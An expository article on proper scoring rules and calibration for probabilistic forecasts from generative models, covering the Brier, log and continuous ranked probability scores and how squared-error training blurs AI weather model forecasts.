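# Scoring Rules and Calibration Checks for Probabilistic Forecasts from Generative Models

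## Probabilistic forecasts and the idea of a proper score

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over what may happen. A forecast of tomorrow's noon temperature, for example, would spread probability across all possible temperatures instead of giving a single value such as 21 °C. Forecasters in many fields now issue probabilistic forecasts because people who act on a forecast often need more than the most likely value. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) mentions health authorities planning hospital capacity, grid operators balancing supply against demand, and financial risk managers, whose work depends far more on the tails of a distribution than on its centre.

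A forecast's *predictive distribution* is the probability distribution it assigns to quantities observed later. Classical statistical methods usually express it as a formula, such as a normal curve with a stated mean and spread. A generative model instead produces samples, with each run giving one complete possible future. A set of these samples is called an *ensemble*, and each sample is a *member*. If 30 of 100 members have rain in Leeds on Friday, the forecast chance of rain there is about 30%.

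### How generative models produce samples

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data. To make a forecast, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the present state of the system, until a plausible future state remains. Starting from different noise gives a different ensemble member. A noise-driven network takes random numbers as an extra input and produces a member in a single pass. This avoids the repeated denoising that, according to *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026), makes diffusion ensembles computationally intensive. An autoregressive model builds a long forecast by drawing the next state from a distribution that depends on the current state, then repeating the process from the state it drew. Many systems combine these designs. GenCast, Google DeepMind's global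 weather model, uses diffusion to produce each new state and moves forward autoregressively in 12-hour steps, as *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles* (2026) describes.

Each ensemble member usually needs its own full run, so N members take N times as much computing time as a single forecast. Evaluators therefore often have only a few dozen samples from which to judge a whole distribution. *ForeSay* (2026), a system for predicting rain from radar images, shares the early steps among members to reduce the computation.

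Some generative models also supply a density, the height of the probability curve at any given value. An autoregressive model that draws each step from an explicit formula can do this, since multiplying the densities of the steps gives the density of the whole sequence. Many ensembles have no available density, as *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) points out, so scores that need one can't be used on them directly.

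A single member usually covers many quantities at once, such as the temperature at every point on a map. A *marginal distribution* is the predictive distribution of one quantity at one place and time. The *joint distribution* covers all the quantities together, including how they depend on each other. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of rain. The chance that at least one of them gets rain is 50% if they always get rain together and 100% if they never do, even though the marginals are the same in both cases.

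### One outcome for each distribution

Each forecast is followed by a single outcome, which provides very little evidence about whether the forecast distribution was right. A 30% chance of rain is compatible with either a wet or a dry day. Inspecting the samples by eye does not help much either. *Generative Forecasting from Coarse Observations* (2026) stresses that realistic samples do not show that a model has learned the right distribution, since a model might generate believable storms twice as often as storms occur. That study could check the distribution because it had a reference ensemble sampled directly from the true distribution of later states given the starting state. No such ensemble exists for the real atmosphere or for an electricity market.

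Forecasters have an archive of past forecasts, each paired with the outcome that followed. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) describes a large archive of this kind as the standard arrangement. Forecasters can judge quality only across the whole archive, and its size limits how much anyone can conclude.

Calibration and sharpness both matter in a probabilistic forecast. *Calibration* is statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. In *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) explains it with rain forecasts. If they are calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other stated probability. For a continuous quantity, 90% intervals should contain 90% of outcomes. *Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and one can measure it before the outcomes are known.

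Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A *climatological forecast* always uses the long-run distribution of past outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of forecasting the maximum temperature in Seattle on the next 4 July from a smoothed record of past 4 July maximums. Such a forecast is calibrated by construction and equally good a day or a year ahead, but it is often too wide to be of much use. Gneiting and Raftery say forecasters should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, so a single score that ranks forecasters has to reflect both sharpness and calibration.

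### Scoring rules and propriety

A *scoring rule* is a function S(F, y) that takes a predictive distribution F and the outcome y and returns a number. Lower is better here, though some of the literature, including Gneiting and Raftery, uses the opposite sign. For an archive of n forecasts the evaluator takes the mean,

(1/n) × [S(F₁, y₁) + … + S(Fₙ, yₙ)].

Any formula in F and y would fit this description, including formulas that favour bad forecasts, so there has to be a test for a sound one. Suppose that the outcome Y really follows some distribution G. The scoring rule is *proper* if, for every F and G,

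E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y),

where E stands for the average over outcomes drawn from G. In words, no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. The rule is *strictly proper* if no other forecast does as well, so that equality holds only when F = G. Lindgren shows that averaging preserves propriety even when every case in the archive has a different true distribution, which is the normal situation with real data.

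*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one loss as an example of a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. This loss depends only on whether the stated probability fell on the correct side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% receive the same score whatever happens. The true probability always achieves the best expected score, but so do many other forecasts.

Now take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let p be the probability she states. A natural-looking penalty is the distance |p − y|. By her own reckoning she will pay 1 − p with probability 0.7 and p with probability 0.3, which comes to

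0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

This keeps falling as p rises, so her best move is to announce certain rain. If the penalty is the square of the distance instead, (p − y)², she expects to pay

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

and the minimum is at p = 0.7, her honest belief. The squared penalty is the *Brier score*, and it is strictly proper.

| Stated chance of rain | Expected linear penalty | Expected Brier score |
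|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Propriety matters even when the forecaster is a neural network and "honesty" is only a figure of speech. Tuning a model to minimise the linear penalty will push its forecasts towards 0% and 100%. Du also makes the point that propriety matters without a human forecaster, in the context of choosing parameters.

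The linear score can also reward a misstated forecast when the quantity is continuous. For discrete outcomes, the penalty is one minus the probability given to what happened. Its continuous counterpart is minus the density at the outcome, and lower is better. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) tested this score in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, using a synthetic experiment with 10,000 cases. The time until a product failed was the sum of three random durations. One simulated forecaster knew the first two durations and stated the correct distribution for the third. Another knew the same two but assumed a third duration with half the true mean. The linear score ranked the mistaken forecaster first, at −0.670 against −0.502. Two strictly proper scores ranked the correct one first: the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), at 0.495 against 0.576,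 and the log score, at 0.992 against 1.290.

Another improper score adds the forecast variance to the squared error of the forecast mean. It looks even more reasonable because it resembles the textbook formula "bias squared plus variance". Lindgren works out its expected value and finds that the best variance to state is zero, whatever the true distribution.

### Where the idea came from

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau, where there was concern that forecasters would pay more attention to the verification system than to the weather and start "playing the system". I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy was the first to state the condition of propriety clearly, in 1956. The word "proper" apparently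 came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Most of this work concerned events with only a few possible outcomes. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, extended it to continuous quantities by scoring the forecast probability that the value will fall below a threshold u and adding up the scores over all thresholds. Their 1976 article, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, is the usual reference for the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery, in a report that became a journal article in 2007, then characterised the proper scores for general kinds of outcome by matching them with convex functions.

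### What a forecaster can and cannot remove

The expected Brier score in the rain example was 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The first term, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, comes from the uncertainty of the weather and does not depend on the forecast. The second term is the squared distance between the stated probability and the true one, so it is zero when the two are equal. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives the same split for any yes-or-no event.

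Every proper score with finite expected values splits this way. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes follow G. Then

S(F, G) = S(G, G) + [S(F, G) − S(G, G)].

The term S(G, G) is the *entropy*, the score that the true distribution would get. The bracketed term is the *divergence* of the forecast from the truth. A score is proper exactly when the divergence is never negative, and strictly proper when the divergence is also zero only for F = G.

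Even a perfect forecaster has a mean score above zero when outcomes are uncertain. One who correctly states 70% every day will average 0.21, while one who correctly states 95% will average 0.0475 because the weather is more predictable. A lower mean score in one season or region may therefore only mean that the season or region was easier to forecast. But when two forecasters face the same cases, the entropy is the same for both and cancels in the difference between their scores, so an evaluator can rank them without knowing G.

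The entropy depends on the information available to the forecaster. Taggart and colleagues compared three forecasters who each stated the correct distribution given their information. The one who knew none of the three durations had a mean CRPS of 1.374, the one who knew the first had 0.949, and the one who knew the first two had 0.495. All three are calibrated and differ only in sharpness. Some of the uncertainty that seems irreducible to the least informed forecaster is a divergence when judged against the best informed one, because better information would have removed it.

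Meteorologists commonly compare performance across seasons or places using a *skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's mean score to that of a reference forecast, typically climatology. In Brier's paper, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his version of the score, which adds up both categories (rain and no rain) and so runs from 0 to 2. Had the forecaster stated a climatological probability of, say, 20% every time, the score would have been 0.44. The skill is then 1 − 0.19/0.44, or about 0.57. A skill of zero would mean the forecasts were no better than climatology, and a negative value would mean they were worse.

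Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the denominator also depends on the outcomes. For the Brier score, the gain from exploiting this becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With a small archive, it is safer to rank forecasters by the plain mean score.

### Why proper scores can disagree

If one of the competing forecasters states the true distribution, every strictly proper score ranks that forecaster first in expectation. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) calls this the perfect model scenario. In practice no forecaster states the true distribution, and in this imperfect model scenario proper scores often favour different forecasts. They differ because each score has its own divergence, and although every divergence is zero at the true distribution, each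 measures distance from it differently.

Suppose again that the true chance of rain is 70%, and compare forecasts of 50% and 88%. The 88% forecast is slightly closer to the true chance and has the better expected Brier score, 0.242 against 0.250. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, reverses the order, with an expected score of 0.69 for the 50% forecast and 0.73 for the 88% forecast. Machete proved that such reversals are always possible when the true chance is not exactly 50%, because the log score penalizes overconfidence in the likelier result more than underconfidence of the same size.

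The reason is clearer if we consider people who take precautions against rain whenever the stated chance exceeds a personal threshold c. They lose c if they take precautions on a dry day and 1 − c if they get wet without them. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the scoringrules software package, states that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds. The 50% forecast misleads people whose thresholds lie between 50% and 70%, and the 88% forecast misleads those whose thresholds lie between 70% and 88%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows towards 0 and 1, so it gives more weight to the people misled by the 88% forecast.

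Proper scores can also rank continuous forecasts differently. Du considers outcomes from a standard normal distribution and two forecasts with the right centre but the wrong standard deviation, σ for one and 1/σ for the other. For σ = 2, the wide forecast does better on the log score (1.74 against 2.23, where lower is better), but the narrow one does better on the CRPS (0.61 against 0.66). Du cautions against concluding that either score generally favours wide or narrow forecasts.

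More data will not resolve such differences between scores. In the experiment by Taggart and colleagues, one forecaster knew only the first duration but used that knowledge correctly, and another knew the first two but overestimated a third duration by a factor of three. The less informed forecaster had the better CRPS, 0.949 against 1.001, but the worse log score, 1.858 against 1.429. Both differences were statistically significant. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) cites a result by the econometrician Andrew Patton that scores can rank forecasters differently when a forecast comes from a misspecified model, when it contains estimation error, or when neither forecaster's information includes all of the other's. Real forecasting systems usually meet at least one of these conditions. Waghmare and Ziegel see no way to avoid the problem,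 and conclude that whoever runs the comparison must choose the score according to which errors matter in the application.

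## Why average error rewards blurred forecasts

Many evaluations reduce a forecast to a single value and measure how far that value is from the outcome. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in *Monthly Weather Review* used squared error. Developers of AI weather models have also used both measures as training losses, the quantities that training is designed to reduce. Their wide use matters for generative forecasts because each measure depends on only one summary of the predictive distribution.

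### The mean and the median

Suppose the outcome Y has mean μ and variance σ², and a forecaster has to name one value x. Her expected squared error is

E(x − Y)² = σ² + (x − μ)²,

so she does best by naming the mean. The Brier score for rain was a special case, in which the mean is the chance of rain and so fixes the whole distribution. For a temperature or a rainfall amount, countless distributions share the same mean, and squared error can't tell them apart.

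Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median. If a forecaster raises her forecast x slightly, her error grows for outcomes below x and shrinks by the same amount for outcomes above it. Raising x therefore reduces her expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above x.

The mean and median can be far apart when a distribution is lopsided. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value. One forecaster knew and stated the true mean for each day, while a "pessimist" said 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. The median was less than half the mean, and stating the median would have reduced her absolute error to 0.86. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) likewise argues that it is incoherent to apply absolute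 error to conflict forecasters who reported means, because they would have reported medians had they known absolute error would be used.

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, show how much the choice of summary can matter. They simulated 10,000 cases of a weather quantity and treated the mean, median and 90% quantile of the true distribution as forecasts from competing models. The quantile loss in the last column penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

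| Value issued | RMSE | Mean absolute error | 90% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 |

All three "models" have the same information about the weather, and each comes first on one measure.

### A forecast of something that never happens

Suppose the wind will blow at a fixed speed from either the west (+1) or the east (−1) with equal chance, depending on which side of town a storm passes. A forecast of x has expected squared error 1 + x², which reaches its minimum of 1 at x = 0. The best forecast by this measure is therefore calm, which never happens.

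If the outcome is equally likely to be −1 or +1, a forecast of 0 is impossible, but its squared error is always 1. One sample from a generative model that has learned the true distribution perfectly matches the outcome half the time, with zero error. Otherwise it has the wrong sign, and the squared error is 2² = 4. The perfect model's mean squared error is therefore 2, twice that of the impossible forecast. Absolute error doesn't help, since it averages 1 for both.

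The factor of two holds for any distribution with a finite variance. A sample from the true distribution and the actual outcome are independent draws with the same mean and variance σ², so their expected squared difference is 2σ². Forecasting the mean gives an expected squared error of only σ². The RMSE of a single sample is therefore √2, or about 1.41, times that of the mean. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, trace this result to a 1974 paper by C. E. Leith.

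The same factor appears in long forecasts. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) notes that the RMSE of a persistence forecast, which repeats today's weather, eventually levels off at √2 times that of a climatological average. A model with realistic weather should level off at the same RMSE, because its forecasts eventually have no more connection to the outcome than today's weather does. Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that when the lead time (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes) is long, a single forecast can beat this limit only by varying less than real weather.

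Averaging M members of a calibrated ensemble reduces the expected squared error to (1 + 1/M)σ². With nine members, a single member's RMSE should be 1.34 times that of the ensemble mean. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports ratios between 1.33 and 1.35 for every field five days ahead, which is consistent with a calibrated ensemble.

Evaluators of ensembles often report the RMSE of the ensemble mean, which avoids penalising individual members for being realistic but can't show whether they are realistic. In the ±1 example, a large, correct ensemble has half its members at each value, so its mean is 0. An ensemble whose members have all collapsed onto 0 has the same mean, so both have a mean squared error of 1. With only ten members, the correct ensemble does slightly worse on average, at 1.1, because chance moves its mean away from 0.

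The Brier score distinguishes the two ensembles. For the event that the outcome is positive, the large correct ensemble gives a probability of 50% and scores 0.25, while the collapsed ensemble gives 0% and averages 0.5. The squared error of the ensemble mean is proper but not strictly proper, because any distribution with the right mean scores equally well. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) uses it, with the warning that it is not enough on its own to assess a forecasting system.

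### The double penalty

On a map, the same problem is called the *double penalty*. As Skok and Pic (2026) explain in *A Dataset of One-Dimensional Idealized Probabilistic Fields*, a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the storm occurred and once where the forecast had it. A forecast with no storm is penalized only where the storm occurred, so it scores better than one with a storm slightly out of place.

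Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall on exactly one of four neighbouring districts, each equally likely. The table gives the expected error summed over the four districts.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in one district, picked at random | 150 | 15 |
| No rain anywhere | 100 | 10 |
| 2.5 mm in every district | 75 | 15 |

Squared error favours the drizzle, even though no district will get 2.5 mm. The drizzle is the mean of the true distribution and the random pick is a sample from it, so the random pick's expected squared error is again twice the drizzle's. Absolute error favours a forecast of no rain, because each district will probably stay dry and so has a median rainfall of zero.

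Average error penalizes misplacement most heavily for small features. If a forecast displaces a wave-like pattern of amplitude A, its mean squared error is A²(1 − cos φ), where φ is the displacement as an angle and 360° is a full wavelength. Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, which is lower once φ passes 60°, or a sixth of a wavelength. That is 500 km for a pattern with a wavelength of 3,000 km, but only 50 km for one with a wavelength of 300 km.

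A forecaster can also keep the wave but make it weaker. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out the best amount of weakening. Let the outcome have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ,

which is lowest at s = ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an expected squared error of 1, no better than always giving the long-run average. Halving its variability brings the error down to 0.75.

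### What happens in trained models

Training a neural network on squared error pushes it to weaken its forecasts in this way. Subich and colleagues tracked this effect in a coarse version of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that makes single forecasts. For temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km, the amplitude of the forecasts stayed close to their correlation with the truth, as the formula implies. The network smoothed these patterns away early in training, then restored them only partly as it learned to predict them.

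The blurring grows with lead time because less of the fine detail is predictable further ahead. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, compared GraphCast with GenCast for Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. One day ahead, GraphCast's humidity map was blurry and resembled the average of 50 GenCast samples, while the individual samples were sharp. Fifteen days ahead, GraphCast's map and the GenCast average were both blurrier, but the individual samples were just as sharp. Other models have the same problem. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates and found a loss of fine-scale energy in every architecture trained on squared error.

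Averaging also distorts quantities calculated from the forecast. In the east-or-west example, the mean wind is zero, although the wind speed is never zero. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average. For GenCast, they calculated the speed separately for each sample and found very little bias.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained AIFS, which makes single forecasts, to minimize squared error. It trained a closely related model, AIFS-CRPS, which makes ensembles, to minimize a loss based on the CRPS. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) compared maps of the models' north–south wind forecasts one day and ten days ahead. AIFS lost small-scale detail between day one and day ten, while members of the AIFS-CRPS ensemble showed no visible blurring. Power spectra, which measure how much a field varies at each length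 scale, showed the same difference.

The models differed in more than their loss. AIFS-CRPS also takes random noise as input, and it coarsens the previous state before adding the predicted change. An early version without the coarsening gained spurious fine detail as the forecast went on, so a forecast that avoids blur can still have too much detail.

### Too little spread

A forecaster can make an ensemble from a single-forecast model by starting it from slightly different states. If the model was trained on squared error, the ensemble tends to be *underdispersed*, meaning its spread is too small for its errors. Lang and colleagues describe this as the usual result for the first generation of AI weather models. Price and colleagues tried to avoid it by adding extra disturbances to GraphCast's starting states, sized to give the best CRPS, but the ensemble was still consistently overconfident.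 It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on CRPS for 27% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time they tested, while GenCast was significantly better than the ECMWF ensemble on 97.4%.

Brenowitz and colleagues used a simpler method that treats all models alike, making an ensemble from nine forecasts started 12 hours apart and valid for the same moment. GraphCast's single forecasts had lower RMSE than those of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, and ECMWF's physics-based model, and the gap grew with forecast length. On the ensemble scores, the three were virtually tied. GraphCast's ensemble also had less spread for a given error. Because the nine forecasts started at different times, their spread need not match their error exactly even for a good model, so the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute values.

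They suspected multi-step training, in which a model runs forward on its own output and the loss counts its errors several steps ahead. To test this, they trained versions of one network on one to eleven six-hour steps. More steps cut the RMSE of single forecasts substantially, but improved the CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean much less, because the ensemble spread fell each time the training was lengthened. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that blurring from this kind of training helped even RMSE only up to seven steps, after which forecasts became blurrier without becoming more accurate.

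An ensemble of blurred members can still have enough spread. Subich and colleagues point to a large ensemble built from 29 separately trained networks, which was well calibrated even though each member was too smooth. Training on a probabilistic score can still give the wrong spread. AIFS-CRPS had too much spread outside the tropics for several variables. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the disturbances in its starting states, which were designed for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

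### Changing the loss

Subich and colleagues looked for a loss that would keep single forecasts sharp. They split each field into waves of different lengths. At a given length, let a be the amplitude of the forecast, b the true amplitude and c the correlation between the two patterns. The squared error is then

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c).

The first term penalises the wrong amplitude, and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. But the second term also contains a, so a model can reduce its penalty for misplaced waves by making them weaker. The new loss replaces ab with the larger of a² and b², so weakening the forecast below the true amplitude no longer reduces that term. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, lowering the forecast amplitude from 1 to 0.5 reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.75 but raises the new loss from 1 to 1.25.

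Retraining GraphCast briefly with this loss improved its effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which its forecasts are realistic, from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures are based on different criteria. The original model had lost a quarter of its energy at 1,250 km, while the retrained model had too much energy at scales finer than 160 km. Ensembles of nine retrained-model forecasts started at different times also had more spread and a better CRPS, while the RMSE of their mean changed little. In the 2022 season, the retrained model mostly corrected GraphCast's tendency to make tropical cyclones too weak and placed them just as accurately.

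In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tested the loss on a separate model from the UK Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. RMSE rose by a few per cent, but the forecasts kept much more of their small-scale variation. Forecast peak winds in Hurricane Ian were closer to the truth, although the model still made the central pressure too high and tended to overestimate winds in extreme events more generally. When the team combined the new loss with two other changes, RMSE was very close to that of the original model. Forecasts can become much more realistic with little increase in RMSE because large-scale patterns contain most of the variation, and errors in them dominate the average.

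The new loss still produces a single forecast. It may be a realistic possible future, but it has no probabilities attached.

### When the mean is enough

Some users only need the mean. Someone estimating total rainfall over a river basin can add up the mean forecasts for each part of it, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when rainfall in one part depends on rainfall in another. The forecast of 2.5 mm of drizzle in every district is good for this purpose because it gives the correct total of 10 mm, and its expected squared error is half that of a realistic storm in a random place. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, notes that good forecasts of average weather are sufficient for some applications.

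The mean must be the mean of the quantity the user cares about. Mean wind is not enough to calculate mean wind power, for the same reason that GraphCast's averaged winds gave speeds that were too low. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which error measure will apply or which summary to report. If the summary is the mean, squared error is a suitable measure, and the forecaster should provide a blurred map.

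Comparisons between AI and physics-based models are harder because developers can train an AI model directly on the chosen measure. Gneiting and colleagues still prefer naming the measure in advance, but they propose an alternative for cases where that would be unfair. They use the same statistical procedure, fitted to the outcomes, to convert each model's single forecasts into distributions, and then calculate the CRPS. In their simulation, the mean, median and 90% quantile all score 3.52 because they contain the same information. On real weather data, GraphCast still beat ECMWF's leading physics-based single forecast, so its advantage did not come only from training on squared error.

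## The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the quality of the whole predictive distribution of one real-valued quantity, such as the temperature at one place or the price of electricity in one hour. It suits generative models because an evaluator can compute it directly from ensemble members, without a density. Developers also train weather models on the CRPS, often with only two members per forecast, and the details of the formula matter a good deal when there are so few.

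### Three forms of the score

Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the quantity will be z or less. F is the forecast's *cumulative distribution function*, which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. Someone who already knew the outcome y would give a probability of 0 for every z below y and 1 for every z from y upwards. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between F and this step:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

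where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the squared gap is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is z or less, so the CRPS is the sum of Brier scores over all thresholds, as Matheson and Winkler designed it. This form makes it easy to see why the score is proper. Stating the true probability at a threshold gives the best expected Brier score there, and the true distribution does this at every threshold at once.

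Suppose an ensemble has members 1, 2 and 4, and the outcome is 3. The forecast and the step agree below 1 and above 4. Between 1 and 4, they differ as follows.

| Thresholds | Forecast probability | Step | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 2 to 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 3 to 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 |

Each interval has length 1, so the CRPS is 6/9, or 0.667.

The same score has a form that needs only samples:

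CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The score is the average error of a draw, minus half the average distance between two draws. For an ensemble with members x₁, …, x_M this becomes

(1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

In the example, the errors are 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.333. The distances over all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, add up to 12 and also average 1.333. Subtracting half the average distance from the average error gives 0.667 again.

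If all the probability sits on a single value x, there is no spread to subtract, so the CRPS equals the absolute error |x − y|. This lets evaluators compare ensembles with single-valued forecasts on one scale. The CRPS also has the same units as the forecast quantity. An average CRPS of 0.5 °C is as bad as single-valued forecasts that miss by 0.5 °C on average. Because temperature and wind have different units, evaluators must choose weights before averaging their scores.

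A third form of the CRPS uses quantiles. The forecast's quantile at level τ, written q(τ), is the value that the outcome should fall below with probability τ. The quantile loss at that level is τ(y − q(τ)) if the outcome y is above the quantile and (1 − τ)(q(τ) − y) if it is below. The CRPS is twice the integral of this loss over all levels from 0 to 1.

In the example, member 1 supplies the quantiles for the lowest third of levels, member 2 for the middle third and member 4 for the highest third. Their contributions to the score are 2/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Member 2 is closer to the outcome than member 1 but contributes more, because a good ensemble should have some low members and the loss therefore penalizes low quantiles only lightly for falling below the outcome. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), which presents an NVIDIA weather model, gives a formula of this kind for ensembles.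 Sorting the members first makes the score much faster to compute than looping over every pair.

### Why the spread term is halved

The factor ½ is what makes the score proper. To see why, suppose the outcome Y follows a distribution G. A threshold z lies between X and Y when one of them is below it and the other above, and the distance between them is the total length of such thresholds. Averaging over draws gives

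E|X − Y| = ∫ [F(1 − G) + G(1 − F)] dz,

and in the same way E|X − X′| = 2∫ F(1 − F) dz. Subtracting half of the second from the first leaves

∫ (F − G)² dz + ∫ G(1 − G) dz.

The second integral is the entropy, and the first is the divergence, which is zero only when F = G. (All of this assumes that the distributions have finite means.)

The terms combine into a square only when the factor is ½. For members −7, 3 and 13 and an outcome of 3, the correct CRPS is 2.2. Without the ½, the full average distance is subtracted and the score becomes −2.2. Moving the outer members ten times further out, to −97 and 103, improves the faulty score to −22.2 but worsens the correct one to 22.2. A model trained on the faulty version could therefore lower its loss without limit by spreading its members apart. Leaving out the spread term altogether encourages too little spread, because the score is then the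 members' average absolute error, and the best ensemble has every member at the median of the outcome's distribution.

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, another family of NVIDIA weather models. Its evaluation formula omits the ½ from the spread term, which is right only if the sum counts each pair of members once, but its training loss includes the ½. The paper describes the spread term in that loss as a penalty on excessive spread, but the term has a minus sign, so it rewards spread, and the error term limits it.

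The CRPS distinguishes between the two ensembles in the earlier east-or-west wind example, which the squared error of the mean could not do. A large correct ensemble scores 0.5, and one that has collapsed onto calm scores 1.

### The cost of a small ensemble

An ensemble is only a sample from the model's distribution, and the ordinary CRPS penalizes it for being small. In a perfect ensemble, the members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution. Let D be the average distance between two such draws. The average error of a member is then D. In the spread term, M of the M² ordered pairs match a member with itself and have a distance of zero, so the average distance over all pairs is D(1 − 1/M). The expected score is

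D − ½D(1 − 1/M) = ½D(1 + 1/M).

With infinitely many members, the expected score would be ½D. A perfect ensemble of M members therefore scores 1 + 1/M times this ideal value on average, which is 10% too high with ten members and 2% with fifty. With one member, the expected score is twice the ideal, as was the expected squared error of a single sample.

For an imperfect forecast, the extra penalty is E|X − X′|/(2M), which grows with the forecast's own spread. A small ensemble can therefore lower its expected score by being too narrow. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the members come from a normal distribution with the right mean and standard deviation s. The expected score is then proportional to

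√2 · √(1 + s²) − (1 − 1/M)s.

The last column of the table gives the value of s that minimizes this.

| Members | Score of a perfect ensemble, relative to the ideal | Standard deviation with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

The distortion is small when evaluating a forecast with 50 members, but a model trained on the ordinary CRPS with two members would learn a spread just over a third as large as it should be.

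### The fair CRPS

The *fair CRPS* corrects this by averaging the distance only over pairs of different members:

(1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

For members 1, 2 and 4, the fair CRPS divides the total distance of 12 by six pairs instead of nine. The average distance is 2, half of it is 1, and the fair CRPS is 1.333 − 1 = 0.333. If the members are independent draws, the expected fair CRPS equals the score of the model's full distribution, whatever the number of members.

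With two members, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. With more members, it is the average of this quantity over all pairs. In the example, the outcome 3 lies between 1 and 4 and between 2 and 4, but it is 1 above the interval from 1 to 2. The fair CRPS is the average over the three pairs, 0.333.

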